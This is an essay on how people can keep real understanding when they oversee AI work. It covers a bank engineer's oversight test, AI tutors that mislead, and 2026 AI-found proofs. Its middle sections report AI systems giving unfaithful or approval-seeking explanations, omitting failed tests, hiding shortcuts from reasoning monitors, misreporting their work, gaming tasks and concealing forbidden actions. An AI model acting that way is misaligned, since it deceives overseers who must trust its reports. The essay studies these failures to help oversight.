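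The argument is a warning about what could happen and doesn't measure how often it does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* agrees that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this will get worse as access gets easier. But it points out that some apparent overconfidence is a statistical effect. If test scores depend partly on luck, many of the lowest scorers will have been unlucky, and they will seem to have overrated themselves even if they judged their own ability accurately.

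In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions the general claim that scientists overestimate how much they understand. Every scientific explanation is incomplete because the world has more causes than any theory can include, so incompleteness alone doesn't prove that scientists are deluded. Scientists who treat their theories as provisional and try to refute them already know that their understanding is partial. Heck recommends formal models, which turn a vague idea into a definite prediction, and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before they see the data.

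Heck is right that a gap in knowledge becomes an illusion only when people don't realise it is there. But caution alone doesn't reveal the gap. Heck's own tools work because they commit people to something that can turn out wrong. An overseer can do the same by writing down what they expect the AI's system to do in a new case before running it.

### A test with six parts

A bank could test an engineer by switching off the AI tutor but leaving the tools the engineer will always have, such as a calculator. It then hands over arguments the engineer hasn't seen, some with planted errors. For each one, the engineer gives a verdict, marks the faulty line if there is one, and states how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100%. Next, the engineer predicts what the system will do with several new inputs. The bank reveals the scores only after it has all the answers. A few months later, it repeats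 the test with new material.

| Part of the test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Working unaided | Success that came from the tutor's help | Skill that depends on having seen the same material before |
| New cases | Memorised answers | Shortcuts that happen to work on the new cases too |
| Predicting the system | A false picture of how it behaves | Mistakes the engineer and the system share |
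| Planted errors | Approval without real checking | Kinds of error the tester never thought of |
| Delayed retest | Forgetting | What the engineer would forget without the practice the first test gave |
| Confidence before the score | Unjustified certainty, or unjustified doubt | Ignorance that the engineer admits |

The easiest way to write a prediction question is to change an input slightly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested with 28 volunteers whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to altered questions. The bank could ask what would happen to a refund if the customer's account had closed that morning.

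When the reasoning is above everyone's level, planted errors have the advantage that the tester knows which line they changed, even if nobody can grade the engineer's own explanation. But the tester also has to be sure that the original reasoning was sound and that the change broke it, which is hardest where there is nothing like a proof checker.

*Designing Against Deskilling* scores confidence in two ways. One compares the score people predict with the score they get. The other pairs a right answer with a wrong answer from the same person and measures how often the person was more confident in the right one. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5, and one of the groups averaged 0.75. The second measure is probably more useful for oversight. An engineer who predicts 65% and scores 65% knows how good they are overall, but may not know which of their verdicts are wrong. If they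 are less sure of the verdicts they got wrong, they can pass the ones they doubt to a colleague.

The bank could also ask the engineer what they would have scored without the course. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) asks students to estimate their score and what they would have scored with the other kind of support. The researchers can then compare the effect students believe AI had with the measured effect. To make the same comparison, the bank would need a second group of engineers who hadn't taken the course.

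### A worked example with 20 arguments

In a hypothetical test, the bank gives an engineer 20 arguments and says that half contain an error. The engineer accepts nine of the ten sound arguments and rejects four of the ten faulty ones. That makes 13 correct verdicts, or 65%, but the engineer catches only 40% of the errors, and the bank wants a reviewer mainly to catch errors. In Palod's experiment, people who read one-sided arguments caught a similar share of the wrong answers, 42%.

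The engineer's stated confidence shows where the trouble lies:

| Verdict | Arguments | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 15 | 90% | 9 (60%) |
| Rejected | 5 | 70% | 4 (80%) |
| All | 20 | 85% | 13 (65%) |

Overall, the engineer is overconfident by 20 points. The gap is 30 points for accepted arguments, while for rejected ones the engineer is slightly underconfident. They are most confident when they accept an argument, which is also when they are most often wrong. Asking a colleague for a second opinion whenever they feel unsure would therefore miss the cases that most need checking.

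The engineer knew that half the arguments were faulty, but in the bank's ordinary work only 20 changes in 1,000 have a serious fault. At the same acceptance rates, the engineer would accept 882 of the 980 sound changes and 12 of the 20 faulty ones. Almost 99% of the accepted changes would be sound, so 90% confidence in an approval would be too low, even though the engineer would miss most of the faults. High confidence in an approval can be reasonable simply because faults are rare, so the bank should tell people roughly how many items are faulty before it judges their confidence.

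### How little 20 arguments can establish

A short test leaves a wide range of possibilities. These are the exact 95% confidence intervals for the engineer's results, assuming each argument is an independent trial:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 13 of 20 | 41% to 85% |
| Sound arguments accepted | 9 of 10 | 55% to over 99% |
| Errors caught | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |

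The engineer could be catching as few as one error in eight or as many as nearly three in four. The test doesn't establish that the engineer can tell sound arguments from faulty ones, because someone who rejected five of the 20 at random would pick at least four faulty ones about 15% of the time. If the engineer also marked the right line in all four, luck would be a much less likely explanation, but the bank still wouldn't know how many other errors the engineer would catch.

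The overconfidence about accepted arguments is easier to establish because it is so large. If each of those 15 verdicts had a 90% chance of being correct, the chance of nine or fewer being correct would be only about 0.2%.

To estimate the share of errors caught to within ten points either way, the bank would need about 92 faulty arguments:

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² = 92.

The bank's target was an engineer who catches 90% of faults. A perfect score on ten faulty arguments wouldn't prove that an engineer had reached it, because someone who catches only 74% would still get all ten about 5% of the time. The engineer would have to catch at least 29 in a row, which someone with a true rate of 90% or less would do less than 5% of the time.

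With tests this short, a fall from four errors caught to two at the delayed retest would be hardly any evidence of forgetting.

The bank can collect more results by planting errors in ordinary reviews over several months, as long as it removes them before anything goes live. This also tests people when they expect fewer faults. Pooled results from several engineers wouldn't show which of them can be trusted with approvals.

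Testing one person thoroughly takes a long time. If each argument takes 15 minutes, 92 faulty and 92 sound ones take 46 hours, more than a working week. That may be worth the time for someone who approves payment software every day. No overseer could finish such a test if each argument were a proof that takes a month to read. Testing single steps would be quicker, but an overseer could judge every step correctly and still not see why the whole argument works.

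## Guarding against an AI tutor that is wrong or misleading

An overseer who can't see why an AI's argument works as a whole will want an explanation, and the AI is the easiest one to ask. Tutoring research assumes a teacher who knows the subject and wants the pupil to learn. An overseer can't assume either about an AI under review.

Suppose the bank's AI agent changes the refund code so that it locks an account before paying out, and the engineer asks what the lock is for. The answer could fail in three ways:

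| Failure | What the agent tells the engineer | What is actually true |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The lock stops a customer from getting the same refund twice | The lock expires after 30 seconds, so a slow second request still gets through |
| Unfaithful | The lock stops double refunds | It does, but the agent added it only because a test failed without it |
| Approval-seeking | The change passed eight tests | It also failed a ninth, which the agent left out |

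An unfaithful explanation can still teach the engineer something true about refunds, but it gives a false picture of the agent, which may go on adding whatever makes a test pass. A mistaken explanation may later lead the engineer to trust an expiring lock in other code. Approval-seeking explanations are probably the hardest to catch, because training has pushed their errors towards places reviewers don't look.

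### Confident mistakes

Language models sometimes answer questions that have no answer. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, used such questions, including one about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. Across many models, those that more often made up a plausible reply also cheated more when they worked as agents, though this link may only reflect what their developers care about.

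An overseer can test a tutor by asking about something that doesn't exist. If an engineer asks about a function that isn't in the payment code and the tutor describes it anyway, the tutor is guessing and will probably guess elsewhere too. The question takes a minute and may save the engineer from a bad tutor, but the engineer won't learn anything about refunds from it.

Another easy check is to ask the tutor to explain the lock again in a fresh conversation. The tutor may give a different explanation if it was guessing the first time, but it will probably repeat an error it learned in training.

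### Explanations that leave out the real reason

A reasoning trace doesn't always show how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by slipping a hint about the answer into each question and looking for cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to pick that answer, almost never mentioned why, and often made up an argument that it was right.

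A learner who studied one of those arguments would be learning a justification written for an answer the model had already chosen. The argument might still be valid, but the learner would have to check it on its merits.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. In 2025 OpenAI research described by Naru News, one AI monitored another for cheating by quitting tests early so that they seemed to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. When researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

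Google had a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, and gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

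If those signs are a fair count of the shortcuts, every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones went from 11 to

126 × 0.364 = 46,

while the ones the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the problem by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half while it was growing.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the suspicious words stayed about as common as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. For a bank, the lesson is to avoid marking an AI tutor down for admitting a guess or a shortcut, at least if the marks are used in training.

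Even without a penalty, written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Explanations shaped to win approval

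Developers often train models on human approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the main model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If a wrong answer that looks right gets as high a rating as a correct one, training can reward the model for making answers look right, whether or not they are.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it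 and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate at either task, but people approved of their answers more often. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) but still made more mistakes.

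Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed judges that something was wrong. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its made-up statistics convinced one judge. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied on running a few tests, which wrong programs now tended to pass.

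One of those programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. If the judge had drawn five tests at random from that set, the program would have passed them all with a probability of about

0.268⁵ = 0.0014,

or once in 700 tries. The judge's own tests were simple ones, and the training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

The models are old, and a reviewer with a whole day might do better than these judges did in minutes. In the programming task, the reward only approximated human approval, though it matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other. The most useful result for anyone building a tutor is that models misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues trained them on whether the models' answers were correct. A tutor trained on its pupils' ratings would probably drift towards smooth lectures, and the Harvard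 physics students felt they had learned more from such lectures than they really had. It would be safer to reward the tutor for how its pupils do later on an unaided test.

Newer models also misreport their own work, and their reasoning often contains no sign of a plan to do so. In a typical example from *why do models task game*, the reasoning says only "Let me summarize what I've done", and a misleading summary follows. It's unclear whether this is deception or a bad habit, but the engineer who reads the summary is misinformed either way. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, though that doesn't establish how honestly they explain their work.

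### When the tutor is more persuasive than any person

Approval-seeking matters more if the tutor is good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems beat debate champions at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Getting someone to donate is different from getting them to accept a faulty proof, but an engineer who has just spent an hour talking to the tutor should be wary of feeling convinced.

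Suppose 90% of the agent's arguments are sound, and the agent can talk the engineer into accepting 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the faulty ones. The engineer's agreement then raises the chance that an argument is sound from 90% to only 91%:

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.91.

The lesson may still have been worthwhile, but the bank should get its verdict from something other than the engineer's reaction to it.

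### A second model that argues the other side

One remedy is debate, in which two advisers defend opposite answers and a person who knows less than either of them decides who is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for them.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a hard reading question, with no chance for either side to reply. The arguments didn't help. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters respond to each other and reveal short quotations from a passage that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88%, compared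 with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor the arguments, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. So persuasive skill, which is a danger in a lone tutor, may be useful when both sides have it.

The newest comparison, Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, is less encouraging. People who saw arguments for and against an answer judged it no better than people who saw only the model's reasoning trace. This may be partly because the arguments came without any back-and-forth. Also, while judges in the reading experiments lacked facts that a quotation could supply, the exam judges had the whole problem in front of them but lacked the skill to solve it, as an overseer usually does with a proof above their level.

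Debate therefore looks most useful when it can narrow the disagreement to something the overseer can check. The engineer can check a second model's claim that the bank's lock expires after 30 seconds by looking up the setting. But if the dispute is over a lemma in algebraic geometry, the engineer may only be able to judge which argument is better written.

The second model, the critic, also has to make different mistakes from the tutor. Suppose the tutor is wrong about 10 claims in 100, and the critic catches 70% of the errors it doesn't share and none of those it does. If it shares no errors with the tutor, it misses three. If it shares half, it misses those five and 30% of the other five, or six or seven in total. Cohn and colleagues found that three leading models made largely the same mistakes when diagnosing pupils, so using a critic from another company is sensible but doesn't guarantee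 that its mistakes will differ from the tutor's.

A debate can teach the judge something. The engineer who checks the setting learns that locks can expire, and may ask about it next time. But these experiments scored the judges' verdicts, so they offer little evidence that judges learned anything they could use on their own.

### Testing claims one at a time

An overseer can also break an explanation into claims and test each one without asking any model's opinion. In mathematics, a proof checker can check a formal statement. In software, if the agent says the lock prevents double refunds, the engineer can remove the lock from a test copy and send two requests at once. If only one refund goes out, something else must be preventing the second, and the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If both go out, the engineer restores the lock and tries again with a long delay between the requests, which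 would expose the 30-second limit.

Wen's judges could run experiments too, and they still accepted wrong programs. The engineer needs tests that the agent had no reason to prepare for. Software can generate thousands of random refunds and check a condition that must always hold, such as whether the money leaving one account equals the money arriving in another. The engineer then doesn't need to know the right result of each refund. If a fault affects one refund in 100, five random tests would find it about 5% of the time, and 300 would find it about 95% of the time.

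A proof checker mainly guards against a wrong verdict, but when it rejects a step, the learner also finds out where the problem is. Experiments probably teach more than the other checks, especially if the engineer writes down a prediction first, because a wrong prediction shows them what they had misunderstood. Neither method can show that an explanation is faithful, because the lock may prevent double refunds even if the agent added it for a reason other than the one it gave.

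Many claims can't be tested this way at reasonable cost. A bank can't reorganise its fraud department twice to find out whether the agent's reason for doing so was correct.

### Questioning a model while altering it

To find out whether an explanation is faithful, someone has to examine the model as well as its output. Kim and colleagues concede that their teaching conversations may fail to expose deception, because a deceptive model could steer the lesson away from whatever it was hiding. They also warn that the picture a model builds of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. In 2025 they thought that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. At the end of 2026, Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions, so that period may already be ending.

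Kim and colleagues reply that questioning a model while altering its network, as described earlier, could still expose a deceiver. Suppose the model says it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income. The researchers suppress the part of the network that seems to represent income and ask again. If the decision stays the same, the model has to explain why. Kim and colleagues compare this to an interrogation in which the police can immediately check each claim against physical evidence. They add that even an ordinary long conversation is hard for a deceiver, who has to keep the story consistent.

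The argument is reasonable, but the paper reports no results from the experiment it describes. A contradiction also wouldn't prove deception, because an honest model may describe its own reasoning incorrectly. If the network holds a second copy of the information about income, the decision would stay the same even though the explanation was true. The point about strain comes from human liars, and a model that can do more and more of its reasoning without writing it down may have little difficulty keeping a false story consistent.

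The method could teach researchers a good deal about the model, since they make a prediction and see the result. But an engineer at a bank who rents the model over the internet can't alter it.

### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools try to read information inside a model that doesn't appear in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first takes a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so a description that leaves out too much will score badly.

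That training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or for making sense to people. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, much as Gemma used "lack" to mean a short answer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in three Claude models, the descriptions read as plausible and became more informative over training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods, and a careful user would have to do the same.

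An AI tutor that can recognise a test may explain itself more honestly during the test than at work, so the bank should hide its checks among real reviews.

A related tool, the J-lens, identifies the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work in which an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. Someone could use such a tool to look for any trace of double refunds in the agent's internal activity while it was writing the lock. Finding a trace would support the agent's explanation, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because the tool might have missed it.

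Detectors can also do worse in practice than in laboratory tests. One method had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training.

Both of the big interpretability teams now have more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes how Google DeepMind's team moved in 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more limited practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey says that tools for turning internal activity into text now help Anthropic monitor its models in use but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

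These tools mostly help the overseer avoid a wrong verdict. They might reveal that the tutor has low confidence in its own explanation, which is a good reason to stop and check, but the engineer would not learn anything about refunds. The tools could teach something new if they uncovered the method a model actually used and someone turned it into a lesson. The bank would also need access to the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models. With a closed model, the bank has to rely on the company that sells it.

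## A case from 2026: mathematicians and proofs they did not yet understand

Like a bank that rents a closed model, mathematicians in 2026 received AI output they couldn't explain. The bank has few ways to find out whether the model's argument is right, but the mathematicians could often check whether a result was true with a calculation or a proof checker. They still had to understand the result, and their experience shows how far experts get in understanding something they already know is correct.

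### What has to happen after someone finds a proof

Finding a proof is only the start of the work, as Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay from August. Four stages follow:

- verification, in which people or machines confirm that the proof is correct
- exposition, in which someone writes it up so that others can follow it
- acceptance, in which other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work
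- absorption into standard theory, in which the result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks

Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages much more than the later ones. In one test with ten unpublished research problems, at least one AI system produced an acceptable solution to seven, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. If AI systems produced 100 proofs a month in some field, checkers confirmed 80, and people wrote clear explanations of ten of those, 840 correct proofs would still lack a clear explanation after a year.

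AI can help with the writing, but Tao thinks a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write proofs, they usually leave signs of where they had difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly, and the polish makes both look equally easy. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers.

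One mathematician's memory is weak evidence that difficulty helps readers learn, and hard papers must also drive some readers away. But it is consistent with the results from the Harvard physics students, who learned more from the lesson that felt worse.

Tao suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. A proof that no human can explain would count as incomplete, even with a certificate.

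### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes in some numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. The map can be undone near any point where the determinant isn't zero. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

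In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables, found with the company's Fable model. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) states it in full. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into (A, B, C), where

A = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

B = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant works out to −2 everywhere. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle one, u = −1/2, so

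A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

You can't tell from the output alone which of the three points it came from, so the map can't be undone and the conjecture is false.

A careful student could check all this in minutes and still have no idea why it works. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. A typical polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three such polynomials have only 360 in total. Tao says the construction looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way.

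### How Tao made it less of a miracle

Other mathematicians soon explained the example in geometric terms. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Tao published a version that needs little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible. It replaces the condition on the determinant with the condition that the map can be undone near every point. The two are equivalent because a polynomial over the complex numbers that is never zero must be constant. The 1,329 cancellations then follow from the new condition, so nobody has to explain them one by one. Tao also replaces ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent curved space inside a five-dimensional one. Tao admits that a few remarkable steps remain.

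Cubic equations offer a short way to see why the map behaves as it does. Take the three outputs and form the equation

2As³ − Bs² + 2s − C = 0.

Substituting the formulas for A, B and C shows that s = x/u is always a solution. The slope of the cubic at that solution is 2/u, which is never zero, so the solution is never a repeated one. A small change in A, B and C therefore moves it only a little. From s and the slope one can recover u, then x, then y and z, so the map can be undone locally. (If u is zero, the same argument works with 1/s.)

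But a cubic can have three different solutions, and you can't tell from the outputs which one the input came from. For the output (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation is −s³/2 + 2s = 0. Its solutions are 0, −2 and 2, one for each of the three points.

Someone who knows this can predict how many points the map sends to a given point. For (1, 0, 0), the equation becomes 2s³ + 2s = 0, which has three solutions (two of them involve the square root of −1), so the map sends three points there. For (0, 0, 0), the equation becomes 2s = 0, so the map sends only one. Someone who had only checked the determinant would have to start again for each new question. Neither explanation describes how the AI found the map, though.

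Another attempt got less far. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses a symmetry of the map. If you multiply x by some number, divide y by it and divide z by its square, the outputs rescale just as simply. That symmetry alone reduces the number of coefficients that have to vanish from 1,329 to 36. Together with two further conditions, it explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them. The paper also states that the conjecture is true for two variables, a case that Tao lists as open, so explanations written by people need checking too.

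### A partial digestion in August

The Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala (HRT) conjecture is about adding copies of a signal that are shifted in time and frequency. A pure tone, which goes on forever, cancels out when you add a copy delayed by half a cycle. The conjecture held that no combination of shifted copies can cancel if the signal has finite energy, as a signal that dies away quickly does.

In August, four mathematicians found a counterexample to the HRT conjecture with AI help. It uses 12 shifted copies of a smooth signal that dies away rapidly. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) explains it largely by comparing it with earlier results. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for up to three copies, for shifts that all lie on a regular grid, and for signals that die away extremely fast. In the counterexample, all but one of the shifts lie on a grid, and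 the signal doesn't die away quite that fast. Because the counterexample falls only just outside the known theorems, a specialist can tell where to look for the idea behind it.

Tao had less repair work to do here than with the Jacobian map, because the four had written the final arguments by hand and included a readable overview and independent numerical checks. But to confirm this counterexample, a reader has to follow a proof that the signal exists rather than plug in three points.

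### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Soon afterwards, Gamburd wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the text in full.

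Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, three specialists in these equations, were among the proof's first readers. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), they report that "deciphering" OpenAI's text was by far their heaviest use of AI. Over several sessions, Claude and ChatGPT helped them extract the main properties of the flow, which they then compared with the text and the Lean code. They don't claim to have verified the construction.

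They nevertheless proved something new about it. They picked out two features of the flow. In a shrinking core around the point where the speed becomes infinite, the flow is perfectly symmetric about an axis. And the part of the flow that is symmetric about that axis speeds up only within certain limits. They then asked what would happen if the force were analytic, which means that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. The main steps are:

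1. If the force is analytic, so is the flow at each moment before the blow-up.
2. The flow is symmetric in the core, so it must be symmetric throughout the region.
3. A symmetric flow that stays within those limits can't reach infinite speed.

So the force in OpenAI's proof can't be analytic. It can't be zero near the blow-up either, because a zero force is analytic. When mathematicians announced a blow-up with no outside force in November, anyone who knew this theorem could predict that the new flow lacked at least one of the two features.

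This is better evidence of understanding than a feeling of clarity, since misunderstanding the construction would probably have led to a false theorem or none. But the three had studied such flows for years, and the main idea came from their own earlier work. They also needed to understand only a few properties of the construction, not how all 166 pages fit together.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the proof to make it more readable, with a new model that makes the inner core easier to explain. They claim no original mathematics, and Tao would like the profession to give such expository work more credit. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) describes a researcher who recognised that OpenAI's construction had the same geometry as a problem he had helped solve in 1998. He spent four days exploring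 the connection with an AI collaborator, although he no longer worked in that field.

People who read OpenAI's written proof may not be studying the argument that the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the written proof doesn't correspond to the Lean proof. The Lean check still verifies the theorem, but it doesn't verify the steps people read.

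### What the checks of the Riemann proof established

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper.

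People all over the world checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

| Question | How the checkers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
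| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a proof that they can't accept a false one |

The communities certified the proof as correct and left explaining its new ideas to future work. People needed to read only a tiny part of the code closely. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

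Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he called that figure a "joke" three days later. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

He seems to have been right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, for human readers, has about 300,000. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report on the rewrite, says volunteers had earlier tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code. They could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled.

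Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would make a paper of just under 1,300 pages, but this relies on Alpöge's joke. With 60,000 pages for the original's 14.7 million lines of actual code, the same calculation gives

76,000 × 60,000 / 14,700,000 = 310 pages.

Even that is very rough, because the compact edition may pack more reasoning into each line.

### Attempts to explain it

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to a running total over the primes, and zeros further to the right add faster-growing waves. A zero on the line, at 0.5, adds a wave that grows like the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A zero at 0.6 would add one that grows like x to the power 0.6, which is about 16 million for the same x.

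The proof first shows that certain combinations of these totals stay barely above square-root size over long stretches of x. It then shows that any zero to the right of the line would push them higher somewhere in those stretches, so there can't be one. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

A patient reader can follow that outline, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses several advanced areas of number theory. The outline includes that step without explaining how it works, like a summary of a bank's software that mentions only that the program detects fraud.

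*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a much more detailed guide to the case of the zeta function. Rubinstein wrote it with three AI systems and calls it a working draft. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. This gives specialists 13 specific statements to work on, which is much more useful than 17 million lines, but it doesn't yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

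The map of the files is also meant to show which area of mathematics each file belongs to. Software classifies the files, but its classifications match a language model's reading of them only about half the time.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well digested they were. A readable proof about an idealised fluid came first, followed by a readable but incomplete write-up of the Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force, and then the Riemann proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the Riemann proof's ideas to take years.

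### Is a certificate enough?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Anyone with enough skill can in principle follow a theorem's proof, so other people's word is never the only reason to believe it. A certificate that no one can follow removes that possibility. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but say mathematicians catch these through a long public process that depends on understanding.

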